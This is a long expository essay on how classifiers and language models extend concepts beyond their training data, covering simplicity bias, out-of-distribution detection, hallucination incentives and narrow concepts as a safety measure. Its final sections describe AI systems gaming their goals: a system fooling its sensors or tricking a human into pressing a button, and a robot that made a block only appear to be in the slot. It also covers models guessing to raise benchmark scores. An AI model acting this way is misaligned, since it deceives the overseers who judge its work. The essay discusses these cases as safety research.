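A program that learns to recognise cats does have a gauge, because people have labelled its training photographs and it can compare its answers with their labels. But the gauge gives readings only for those photographs. How far the program extends the class "cat" beyond them depends on its training objective, the quantity that the learning algorithm minimises. This is usually

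average error on the training examples + λ · complexity,

where λ sets how heavily complexity counts.

The usual error for a classifier is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. In bits, this is the number of bits needed to encode only the labels, as in the version of the number game where someone else picks the numbers. Two classifiers that give the same probabilities on every training example have the same average error, however much they differ elsewhere. The complexity penalty then leads training to select the simpler one, even if its class is far larger.

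### A classifier with one weight

Suppose that each photograph comes down to a single number x. The cats in the training set lie between 1 and 2, and the non-cats between −2 and −1. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies x by a weight w and turns the resulting score into a probability that the photograph shows a cat:

p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)).

If w is 3, the classifier counts every x above zero as a cat, so the class is a half-line. A narrower classifier could use the same score, 3x, up to x = 2.5 and 15 − 3x after that. Its score falls below zero past x = 5, so its class is the interval from 0 to 5.

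| Classifier | p(−1) | p(1) | p(2) | p(5) | p(10) | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-line | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.9999997 | almost exactly 1 | 9 |
| Interval | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.0000003 | at least 21 |

No training example lies above 2, so the two classifiers have the same average error. A common measure of complexity is the sum of the squared weights. The interval classifier needs an extra unit to make its score turn downwards, and the weights of that unit add at least 12 to the sum. The objective is therefore lower for the half-line classifier if λ is above zero, and equal for both if λ is zero.

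A heavier penalty does not keep the class narrow. Making λ about 40 times as large lowers the best weight from 3 to 1. The probability at x = 1 then falls to 0.731, but at x = 10 it is still 0.99995. The score wx grows with x for any positive weight, so the half-line classifier is always more confident about 10 than about any cat it was trained on. If it abstained whenever its confidence was low, it would abstain on its training cats before it abstained on 10.

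Collecting more photographs of the same kind doesn't help either, because a million more cats between 1 and 2 would affect both classifiers' errors equally. The photographs that engineers hold back for testing would also affect both errors equally if they came from the same source.

Giving one class more weight in the average also affects both classifiers equally. If errors on non-cats count 100 times as much and w stays at 3, the best boundary for the half-line moves from 0 to about 0.8, further from the non-cats. But the classifier still accepts 10, because training penalises a false positive only where there is a labelled non-cat.

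A labelled non-cat at x = 10 would distinguish the two classifiers. In this example, a few such points would be enough because there are only two directions away from the data. A small colour photograph has thousands of values, so nobody can label examples in every direction.

### What networks prefer without a penalty

Neural networks often generalise well even when λ is zero, so something besides the objective must determine which of the functions that fit the network learns. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied this with functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. They set a network's weights at random a hundred million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially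 with its complexity, which they measured by how far a compression program could shorten its list of 128 answers.

They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fitted the training half, but the networks still did well on the test half when the true function was simple. Starting from larger random weights weakened the preference for simplicity, and those networks did much worse on simple functions. Neither they nor the original networks did well on very complex functions.

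A preference for simple functions does not always favour wide classes. A function that returns yes for one input and no for the other 127 also has a very short description. Simplicity favours a wide class in the cat example because a half-line needs one boundary and an interval needs two. Research reviewed in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, a related tendency called spectral bias. A score that keeps rising varies less than one that rises and then falls, so this bias probably favours the half-line as well.

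In some cases more data can overcome the preference for simplicity. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treated a network as if it were choosing the shortest two-part message for the labels. They trained networks to say whether a handwritten digit was less than or greater than 5. The images contained three clues: the shape of the digit, a colour that often went with the right answer, and a watermark that helped only if the network had memorised many patterns.

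If the rule based on shape takes 900 bits more to describe than the rule based on colour, but saves 0.4 bits per label, it gives the shorter total description of rule and labels after 2,250 examples. With far more examples, the watermarks can become worth memorising, and the network may then fail on images from a new source. The networks' choices followed the predicted sequence. But the half-line and interval classifiers need the same number of bits for every label, because they agree on all the data. The interval therefore saves nothing per label, and no number of examples can make up for its longer description.

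Whether simplicity bias improves accuracy depends on the task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the bias by changing the function that each unit of a network applies to its input. The standard function, ReLU, leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A search for better functions on more than 20 datasets found almost none that improved image classification. On tables of data, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and functions that allowed sharper changes closed the gap. A weaker simplicity bias also helped when networks had to predict a number instead of a class, and in some tasks where a misleading shortcut was available.

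In the image results, one search ended near the ReLU, and another found wave-shaped functions that classified the test images about as well. Networks built from such different functions may disagree on inputs far from these images, and accuracy on test images from the same source gives no reason to prefer either. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) adds that earlier measures of simplicity bias relied on carefully controlled datasets, so they may be a poor guide to networks trained on ordinary photographs.

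### Why ReLU networks become certain far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved how ReLU networks behave far from their training data in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region the score for every class is a linear function of the input.

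Multiplying any input by larger and larger numbers moves it outwards along a straight line. The line crosses only finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one. From then on, the scores change at constant rates, and the fastest-growing score eventually exceeds the others by an ever larger margin. The network turns scores into probabilities by comparing their exponentials, so the probability of that class approaches 1. This happens in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in the final region.

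The theorem does not determine which class a classifier becomes certain of far from the data. The interval classifier also becomes certain there, but that the input is *not* a cat, as a narrow rule should, though it never outputs "unknown". A network that must choose among ten kinds of object, with no option for "none of these", has no such harmless output, because any class it is certain of is wrong for an input that belongs to none of them.

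The theorem covers only inputs that can grow without limit, and the brightness of a pixel cannot, so Hein and colleagues also tested real images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including cats. For a second version, they added noise images to the training set and penalised any confident answer to them. In a third version, the training procedure searched around each noise image for the variant that made the network most confident, and penalised that confidence. The table gives the networks' average confidence in their top answer, which cannot be lower than 10% with ten classes.

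| Images shown | Ordinary training | With noise images | With worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Objects from 100 other classes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

The extra training worked on noise and largely carried over to house numbers, without making the networks less accurate on their own classes. It did not help with photographs of other everyday objects, which look much more like the training photographs than noise does. Even the network trained on worst-case noise became 99.9% confident when the researchers multiplied noise images by a large enough number. That number was typically about 45, compared with 8 after ordinary training.

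A classifier's confidence can still help detect unfamiliar images, even if it is high on them, because it is usually higher on familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that a classifier of handwritten digits was 91% confident on average when shown random noise, but even more confident on most real digits. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was more confident about a random CIFAR-10 photograph than about a random photograph of an unfamiliar scene 95% of the time. But in Hein and colleagues' test, a confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of new CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

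Other designs can change how a classifier behaves far from its training data. In a radial basis function network, each class score is a sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from these examples the scores approach zero, and Hein and colleagues proved that the class probabilities become nearly equal. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network and adds an extra class that provably gets a higher probability than the original ones far from the data.

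A simple version for the cat example gives "cat" the score 1.5x, "non-cat" the score −1.5x and "neither" the score x² − 4. The odds of cat against non-cat are the same as before, but "neither" scores higher than "cat" once x passes about 2.9. Someone has to choose the 4, or add a term to the objective that penalises the size of the other classes. Otherwise, because every training example is a cat or a non-cat, any probability given to "neither" adds to the training error, and training would keep raising the 4 until "neither" had the highest score only far from the examples.

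### Modelling the photographs as well as the labels

A natural fix is to train a second model on the photographs without their labels, and refuse to classify any photograph to which this model assigns a low probability. This works well in one dimension. A bell curve fitted to the cats between 1 and 2 has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so 10 is about 29 standard deviations from the mean.

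The repair also has a good theoretical basis. A density model assigns a density to each possible photograph, and the densities must add up to 1, so a model that covers a wider range of photographs must give them a lower density on average, as under the size principle.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, a network that can calculate the density of an image exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits it needed for each of the 3,072 values in an image, where fewer bits mean a higher density. It needed 3.39 bits for its training photographs, 3.46 for new photographs of the same kind, and only 2.39 for pictures of house numbers. Over a whole image, house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits than the new photographs, so a filter that rejected low-density images would have rejected dogs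 and horses before house numbers.

The whole distribution of house numbers had shifted towards higher density, not just a few odd images. The same error occurred with two other kinds of density model, and with Glow when the researchers trained it on pictures of clothes and tested it on handwritten digits. Stopping the training early did not help. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

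Nalisnick and colleagues explained the difference for a restricted version of Glow using the averages and variances of the two sets of images and the curvature of the model's density. A bell curve in 3,072 dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose each value in the training images varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Almost all of these images lie about 55 units from the centre, because so many small deviations add up. Foreign images that vary only half as much lie about 28 units from the centre, where the density is higher, so encoding them takes 0.54 fewer bits per value. The density is highest at the exact centre, which is a featureless average image unlike any of the training photographs.

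This suggests rejecting an image if its density is either too high or too low to be typical of the training set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, found that such a test caught the foreign images in several cases where the simpler filter had failed. It cannot catch every foreign image, because two quite different images may have the same density.

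*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failures are most common when the foreign images are simpler than the training images. A model of complicated photographs can encode a plain image in few bits even if it was trained on nothing similar, so here too a simple image can be mistaken for a familiar one. Density also depends on how we record the images. If we replace every brightness value by its square, the photographs stay the same, but their densities change, and sometimes their ranking by density changes too. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) recommends reducing the number of dimensions first and checking the results against an ordinary bell curve.

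These experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and the Glow model was small enough to fit on a single graphics chip. They show that a good density model can be a bad filter, but not how well the much larger image generators of 2026 would work as filters.

### Language models and "I don't know"

After its first stage of training, a language model is also a density model, which assigns probabilities to texts. It learns from texts people have written, with no labelled counterexamples. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if all of those texts were true. A model that always answers "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, and neither would one that only repeats its training texts, but both fit the overall distribution of text badly.

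Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that fits the distribution well has to make mistakes. They turned the language model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. The model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus two corrections that are usually small. One correction depends on how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies, and the usual training objective makes that gap small.

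A model can learn which spellings are valid because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training texts appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen only once is Alan Turing's estimate of how often a new text will contain a fact that was not in the training texts.

A finished system need not make these mistakes. A program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. Developers also train language models further after the first stage, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected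 score than abstaining. Even a randomly guessed birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined graded answers this way.

They propose telling the model in each question to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer (3 points for t = 0.75). If the model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The learner in the number puzzle followed the same rule when it included a number only if the odds were better than c to 1.

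In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. They compared a single answer with a simple check, in which the model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. The wrong-answer percentages here are calculated from their reported scores.

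| Model | Right, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but anyone ranking the models by right answers alone would have left it out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, a version of the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. This is good evidence that the usual scores favour guessing, but it does not measure how much of the guessing comes from developers optimising for those scores rather than from other features of training.

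Language models still often guessed in late 2026. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models expressed doubt in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which makes an expression of doubt a weak sign that an answer is wrong. Some of the questions left out what they referred to, so several readings fitted the words equally well. The models attempted 471 answers to these questions, and they stated which reading they had assumed or mentioned that something was missing in only 27.

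## The cat classifier with a penalty on the size of the class

The training objective for the cat classifier has one term for error and one for complexity, and neither depends on how far the class extends beyond the photographs. In *Open-Category Classification*, Turner proposed adding a third term that does:

error on the training examples + λ₁ · size + λ₂ · complexity.

Size here means the share of possible inputs that the classifier labels as anything other than "unknown", or some function of that share. Turner did not want to teach "unknown" as another class with its own examples, since unfamiliar things have nothing in common except that the classifier has not learned about them. The size penalty makes "unknown" the default answer instead.

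Suppose the inputs in the one-weight example run from −100 to 100, and "unknown" replaces "non-cat". The half-line then covers 50% of the inputs, and the interval from 0 to 5 covers 2.5%. If the interval's extra unit adds 12 to the sum of squared weights, the interval scores better under the new objective when λ₁ is more than about 25 times λ₂.

The penalty can also lead the classifier to leave out a real cat. Suppose there are 1,000 training photographs, λ₁ is 0.2, and the error is the share of photographs the classifier gets wrong. If one cat lies at 8, stretching the interval from 5 to 8 adds 0.003 to the objective, while leaving the cat out adds only 0.001. If four cats lie at 8, leaving them out adds 0.004, so the class expands to include them. Turner considered this behaviour desirable. A separate small interval around 8 would add less to the size of the class, but the complexity penalty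 disfavours a class in two pieces.

A commenter on the post considered multiplying the error by the size of the class, then noticed that a classifier could get a product of zero by labelling everything "unknown". Its class would have size zero, so the product would be zero however many cats it missed. If the error and the size are added instead, every missed cat still increases the total.

### Counting the inputs

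The share is easy to calculate for a decision tree, which classifies an input by asking a series of questions about it. If an image has two grey pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, there are 65,536 possible images. Suppose a tree answers "cat" if the first pixel is between 100 and 149 and the second is below 64, and "unknown" otherwise. It answers "cat" to 50 × 64 = 3,200 of these images, or 4.9%. For a larger tree, one multiplies the sizes of the ranges along each path that ends in "cat" and adds up the results. The number of calculations depends on the number of paths, not the number of possible images, which is 473,480 digits long for colour images of 256 by 256 pixels.

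This calculation also shows why the share itself makes a poor penalty. If a tree restricts each of 20 pixels to half its range, its class covers less than a millionth of the space. Restricting more pixels can then lower the objective by less than a millionth of λ₁, so the penalty barely discourages a class that covers the full range of all the other pixels. Turner expected the share to be negligible and left open which function of it to use.

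The logarithm gives the size penalty in the two-part message, but using it here would bring back the flaw in the product, because it falls without limit as the class shrinks to nothing. In the two-part message, a rule that excludes an example gets an infinite penalty, but a classifier that gives every photograph a 49% chance of being a cat and a 51% chance of being unknown loses only about one bit per cat. A safer choice is the *d*th root of the share, where *d* is the number of values in an image. It equals one half for a class that covers half the range of every value, and zero for an empty class.

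A neural network has no paths to add up. Turner considered extracting a decision tree from it, but the tree might not match the network closely. Another option was to show the network random images and count how many it recognised. But random images are nearly all noise, and Turner expected them to reveal little beyond whether a class goes on forever in some direction.

Nobody seems to have published a test of Turner's penalty on the share of random images that a network recognises. Hein and colleagues' training on noise images comes close, because the penalty amounts to training the network to answer "unknown" to noise. That training did not help with photographs of unfamiliar everyday objects. Such photographs make up a negligible part of the space of possible images, so the penalty hardly affects how the network classifies them.

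Turner suggested testing this more directly by comparing classifiers with and without the penalty on inputs so small that a computer can list them all. This would show whether the penalty works when the size of the class is known exactly, but not whether anyone can estimate that size for photographs.

### Measuring the class in a smaller space

For images, Turner preferred to measure the size of the class after compressing the images. A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers called a code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Turner proposed training a variational autoencoder on the photographs, then training a classifier on the codes and penalising the size of its classes in the space of codes.

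To estimate this size, a program would scan the space much as lidar scans a landscape. It would move inwards along a grid of parallel lines until it reached a known class, then do the same from the opposite side, and repeat for each dimension. It would scan only the surface, because in a space with many dimensions most of a solid's volume lies near its surface.

Turner supported this with a textbook formula about *N* points scattered evenly through a ball of radius 1 in *p* dimensions. The chance that one point lies further than *r* from the centre is 1 − rᵖ, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − rᵖ)ᴺ. Setting this to one half gives the median distance from the centre to the nearest point:

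r = (1 − (1/2)^(1/N))^(1/p).

For 500 points in 10 dimensions, this is 0.52. Even the nearest of the 500 points is usually more than halfway to the surface.

The formula is correct, but it does not make the volume easy to measure. In 10 dimensions, a hole with 90% of the ball's radius contains 35% of its volume, so a volume estimated from a scan of the surface could be very inaccurate. In 100 dimensions, such a hole contains only 0.003% of the volume, but mapping the surface becomes much harder. Overestimating every distance from the centre by 5% multiplies the estimated volume by 1.6 in 10 dimensions and by about 130 in 100.

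The scan also takes a lot of computation. With 10 grid points along each axis, it needs a billion lines for each of the 10 dimensions, and Turner acknowledged that the computation grows exponentially. Random sampling would take less computation in this case. A ball in 10 dimensions fills 0.25% of the smallest cube that contains it, so about 2,500 of a million random codes would land inside, enough to estimate its volume to within about 2%. In 20 dimensions the ball fills only one part in 40 million of the cube, and a million random codes would probably all miss it.

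Even an exact measurement would describe only the space of codes. If the encoder reduces 3,072 values to 10, a vast number of images share each code, and some may look nothing like the training photographs. Turner noted that the codes need enough dimensions to keep unknown inputs apart from the known classes. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, proved a related result for linear compression. They call the region far from all the examples "open space". If a class covers no open space after compression, it covers none in the original space. But if it covers even a little, the amount in the original space may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions removed.

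### Size depends on the measure

Like density, size depends on how we record the inputs, even without compression. Suppose the examples have a brightness between 0.45 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. One class that fits them runs from 0.1 to 0.5 and another from 0.45 to 0.8, so the second is narrower. If the camera records the square of the brightness instead, the first class runs from 0.01 to 0.25 and the second from 0.20 to 0.64, so the first is narrower.

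Muggleton's measure of generality, the probability that a random case satisfies a rule, does not have this problem. But it requires a distribution to draw the random cases from, and nobody has a sample of the unfamiliar photographs that a classifier will be given.

Five years before Turner's post, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed a similar objective for classifiers that will meet classes missing from their training data. They minimised the training error plus a quantity called open space risk:

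R(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

Here f(x) is 1 if the classifier accepts x as a member of the class and 0 otherwise. O is open space, and S is a large ball containing both open space and the examples. The ball is necessary because an infinite space has no uniform probability distribution. The risk is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space.

Bendale and Boult define open space as everything more than a distance r from every example. The table compares the two measures for the one-dimensional cats, assuming that the examples fill the range from 1 to 2 and that r is 1.

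| Inputs accepted as cats | Share of all inputs | Open space risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everything above 0 | 50% | 97% |
| 0 to 5 | 2.5% | 40% |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 1% | 0% |
| 1 to 2 | 0.5% | 0% |
| None | 0% | undefined (0/0) |

Turner's penalty always favours a smaller class, so only the other two terms stop the classifier from accepting just its training examples. Open space risk does not penalise anything within r of an example, so the classifier can accept new cats near its examples without penalty. But someone has to choose r, and if r were 3, the interval from 0 to 5 would also have no risk.

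Scheirer and colleagues applied their idea to the linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary and accepts everything on one side. They added a second, parallel boundary so that the machine accepts only the slab between them. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, point out that the slab still extends infinitely.

In two dimensions the slab is an endless strip. Suppose the strip is 1 unit wide and runs through the centre of a circle of radius 100, with open space beginning 3 units from the centre. About 97% of the strip inside the circle is then open space, so the risk is almost as high as for a half-plane. But when Scheirer and colleagues analysed slabs, they compared the open part with the whole ball (here, the circle) instead of the accepted region, which gives a risk of only 0.6%. As the circle grows, the 97% rises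 towards 100% and the 0.6% falls towards zero, so whether the strip counts as narrow depends on the choice of denominator.

Later methods kept the class bounded by giving each input a score that falls with its distance from the examples, and rejecting inputs that score below a threshold. Bendale and Boult proved that some threshold always reduces open space risk to zero, but warned that the classifier may then hardly generalise.

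According to Geng and colleagues, people usually choose the threshold using only the known classes. One method instead bases the threshold on the number of classes that will appear in use. For 10 classes in training and 30 in use, the recommended threshold is about 0.15, but the number in use is rarely known in advance.

### Spheres and smallest sets

Other methods learn from examples of a single class. David Tax and Robert Duin's support vector data description finds the smallest sphere around the examples and can leave a few outside, with a penalty for each. A sphere is bounded and simple to describe, but it can be far too large. If the examples spread over 10 units in one direction and 1 unit in each of nine others, the sphere needs a radius of about 5 and has at least two million times the volume of a box around the same examples.

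A kernel replaces ordinary distance with another measure of similarity, which lets the boundary bend to follow the examples. Scheirer and colleagues report that the results of a related method, the one-class support vector machine, depend heavily on the choice of kernel. Some common kernels often fit the training examples too tightly.

Deep versions of the sphere method train a neural network to place the examples close to a central point, usually by minimising their average squared distance from it. *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for several classes that also learns the centres. A network can reduce the distance to zero by sending every image to the same point, whether or not it shows a cat. The class then includes every image, even though the sphere has shrunk to a point. Designers can guard against this by restricting the network,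 for instance by removing the constant terms that would let it ignore its input. Turner's autoencoder is less prone to this problem because each code must contain enough information to rebuild the image.

A minimum-volume set is the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%. For the bell curve fitted to the cats earlier, this set runs from about 0.93 to 2.07 and, by design, rejects one cat in twenty. The set contains every point where the density is above a cut-off, so it can fail in the same way as the density models that Nalisnick and colleagues tested.

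For the bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, the set is a solid ball. The training images lie near its surface, and the foreign images lie about halfway to the centre. Hollowing out the ball would exclude the foreign images but reduce its volume by less than one part in 10⁹⁰⁰, so a penalty on volume would not noticeably favour excluding them. Turner's scan would never reach that far beneath the surface.

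### How many unfamiliar images get through

In practice, people usually take a trained classifier and add a rule for rejecting unfamiliar images. One of the best current rules, Mahalanobis++, measures how far an image's features are from the average for the nearest class, allowing for how much the features vary in each direction. It therefore accepts images whose features fall inside a stretched sphere around a class average.

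*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 rules on a strong classifier of 1,000 kinds of object. It set each rule's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then counted the unfamiliar images the rule also accepted. The table gives the result of the best rule for each collection.

| Collection of unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
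| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because nobody can know in advance which rule will be best for the images it will be used on. But some older collections contain familiar objects by mistake, and a rule that correctly accepts them looks worse than it is.

The last collection contains 655 images that used to be in the familiar set under a wrong label. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, that was labelled as an electric ray. More than half show a close relative of the class they were labelled as, such as a different breed or species. The images in this collection had already misled people, so they are harder than most images a classifier would be given.

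Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare images with written names. They had a language model list 20 close relatives of each known class, and lowered an image's score if it matched one of those names. The best model still accepted 51% of the 655 images. When they supplied the true names of the unfamiliar objects instead, it accepted only 6%, so it could distinguish the objects when it had the right names to compare them with.

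*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports worse results for a smaller classifier. The rule with the best average accepted 15% of the iNaturalist images and 70% of the images in the hardest collection. A threshold on the classifier's confidence, as in Hendrycks and Gimpel's early test, accepted 37% and 81% respectively.

A rule for detecting unfamiliar images can look much better than it is when it has been fitted to examples of them. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measured how often such a rule ranks a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one. For classifiers of small photographs in 100 classes, a rule fitted to the classifier's features was right 94.5% of the time when the new unfamiliar images came from the collection used for fitting, but 74.7% of the time when they came from a collection left out of it. A rule that wasn't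 fitted to any unfamiliar images scored 80.8%, so fitting made the ranking worse for collections that were left out.

The fitted rule had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. This supports Turner's doubts about teaching "unknown" as a class, though fitting did not always do harm. For larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the fitted rule scored 91.7% on new collections and the unfitted one 89.1%. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection also did not inflate the scores.

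Some classifiers keep adjusting to new images after training, which helps them cope with changes such as blur or bad weather. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) found that current methods for doing this struggle to classify known classes accurately while also rejecting unknown ones. They also fail to filter out some unfamiliar images, and so learn from them.

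### When a learner can reject unfamiliar inputs

No method can learn to reject every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved several impossibility theorems and concluded that different situations need different methods. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, some errors are unavoidable.

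*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the task can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because an unfamiliar input may lie arbitrarily close to a familiar one. It becomes possible if the two are separated by a gap wider than some known distance τ. Like the closure algorithm, the paper's learner accepts an input only if it cannot be unfamiliar in any situation consistent with the examples. Given the gap, it therefore accepts everything within τ of an example and rejects the rest. Bendale and Boult exclude the same zone from open space, but here the gap in the data determines the zone's radius.

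Such a learner never accepts an unfamiliar input, but it may need an enormous number of examples before it accepts most familiar ones. Covering a 10-dimensional ball with balls a tenth as wide takes at least ten billion of them. Far fewer examples are enough if the familiar inputs occupy only a small part of the space.

Garov and Chaudhuri also found that no gap is needed if the familiar inputs fill a convex region and have a probability density. The learner can then accept the convex hull of the examples. It will eventually succeed, but no number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every such region.

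A fixed gap is a reasonable assumption for some unfamiliar images but not others. Most plants look quite unlike the 1,000 familiar kinds of object, but a Denison barb looks like several familiar fish. A radius small enough to exclude the barb might also exclude new photographs of those fish.

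## A burrito made by a machine: narrow concepts as a safety measure

A classifier deals with whatever photographs people give it. If it wrongly labels one in a million of them "cat", there is only about a 0.1% chance that it will make this mistake in a thousand photographs. A machine that makes things to order chooses which member of a concept to make. If it searches for the member that is cheapest to make, and that happens to be the one bad member in a million, it will make the bad one every time.

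Taylor and colleagues imagine a machine that has to make screwdrivers after scanning 10,000 of them and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups might cover shape and hardness but not length. Tiny screwdrivers would then count, and they are cheap to make because one a hundredth of the usual length needs only a millionth of the steel. The narrowest rule also fails, because the machine cannot copy any of the 10,000 screwdrivers to the precision of its scans, so nothing it made would count as a screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues wanted a rule that would lead the machine to make a fairly average one. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that when a goal depends on only some features of the result, optimisation often pushes the other features to extremes.

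Choosing the object that a classifier is most confident about does not help. The one-weight cat classifier was more confident about 10 than about any cat in its training set, so the input it is most confident is a cat lies at the edge of the input range. A classifier needs negative examples that resemble those it will encounter in use, but a search finds strange objects that nobody thought to include. Engineers can label some of these and add them to the training set, but people find such objects hard to judge, and the neural networks of 2016 could still be fooled by others. Taylor and colleagues also considered training one network to make objects that another cannot tell from real screwdrivers. But the second network may detect differences that the machine cannot remove, for example because it lacks the exact shades of paint.

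### Five burritos and no poison

In Yudkowsky's example on Arbital, a very capable AI system has to make a burrito. It has seen five burritos and five other things, and none of the ten contained poison, so the simplest rule that separates them need not mention poison. The user could add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the system might still accept one with ricin. If the user added ricin as well, it might still accept one with radioactive iodine. Yudkowsky hoped that with a narrow rule the user would not have to think of every poison, because the five good burritos contain none.

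The smallest-rectangle method from the insulin example shows how this could work. Applied to ingredients, it would find the smallest and largest amount of each substance in the five burritos. Every poison's range is zero to zero, so the rule excludes all poisons without naming any. It also excludes avocado if none of the five contained it. But it accepts every combination of amounts within the ranges, so it could allow two ingredients that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

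More examples would not make the simple rule safe. In the discussion of *Communicating concepts in value learning*, a commenter supposes that the system has seen millions of good burritos and millions of bad ones. People or nature could already make all of these, but they are a tiny part of what a system with superhuman engineering skill could make. A burrito with a microscopic self-replicating robot inside would resemble the good examples more than the bad ones, because no example of either kind contained such a robot and the burrito matches the good ones in every other respect.

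### Burritos, not pictures of burritos

A poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one, so no rule about photographs can separate the two, however narrow it is. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the boundary to apply to the objects that cause the photographs. The system would need to model those objects and look for a narrow concept within that model.

Taylor and colleagues describe a system that learns to put food in a room from the readings of a camera, a set of scales, and a person who presses a button on seeing food. A printed picture of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight, and a trick that gets the person to press the button would together produce the same readings as a sandwich. The training data therefore fit both "put a sandwich in the room" and "make the sensors report a sandwich".

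Taylor and colleagues suggest comparing states of the world by what each would lead the system to observe later. A picture of a sandwich and a real sandwich would then count as different states, because moving the camera would reveal that the picture was flat. This fails if the system replaces its sensors' signals with a simulation, which could show a sandwich from every angle. They therefore suggest requiring the description of the world to change slowly. Just before the simulation starts, the system could still check the room and find no sandwich, and a slowly changing description could not switch to "sandwich" as soon as the simulation began. They had not worked this out formally or tested it.

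Something similar has happened with a real robot, according to a commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, who heard about it from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team showed the robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success, and then trained it to do whatever it recognised as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, but in a position where the block appeared to be in the slot in the camera images. The commenter thought the team had solved the problem by also giving the robot the positions of its joints. This is a second-hand account of one robot, but it shows that a system does not need to be very capable to find such a gap.

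### Making it in the usual way

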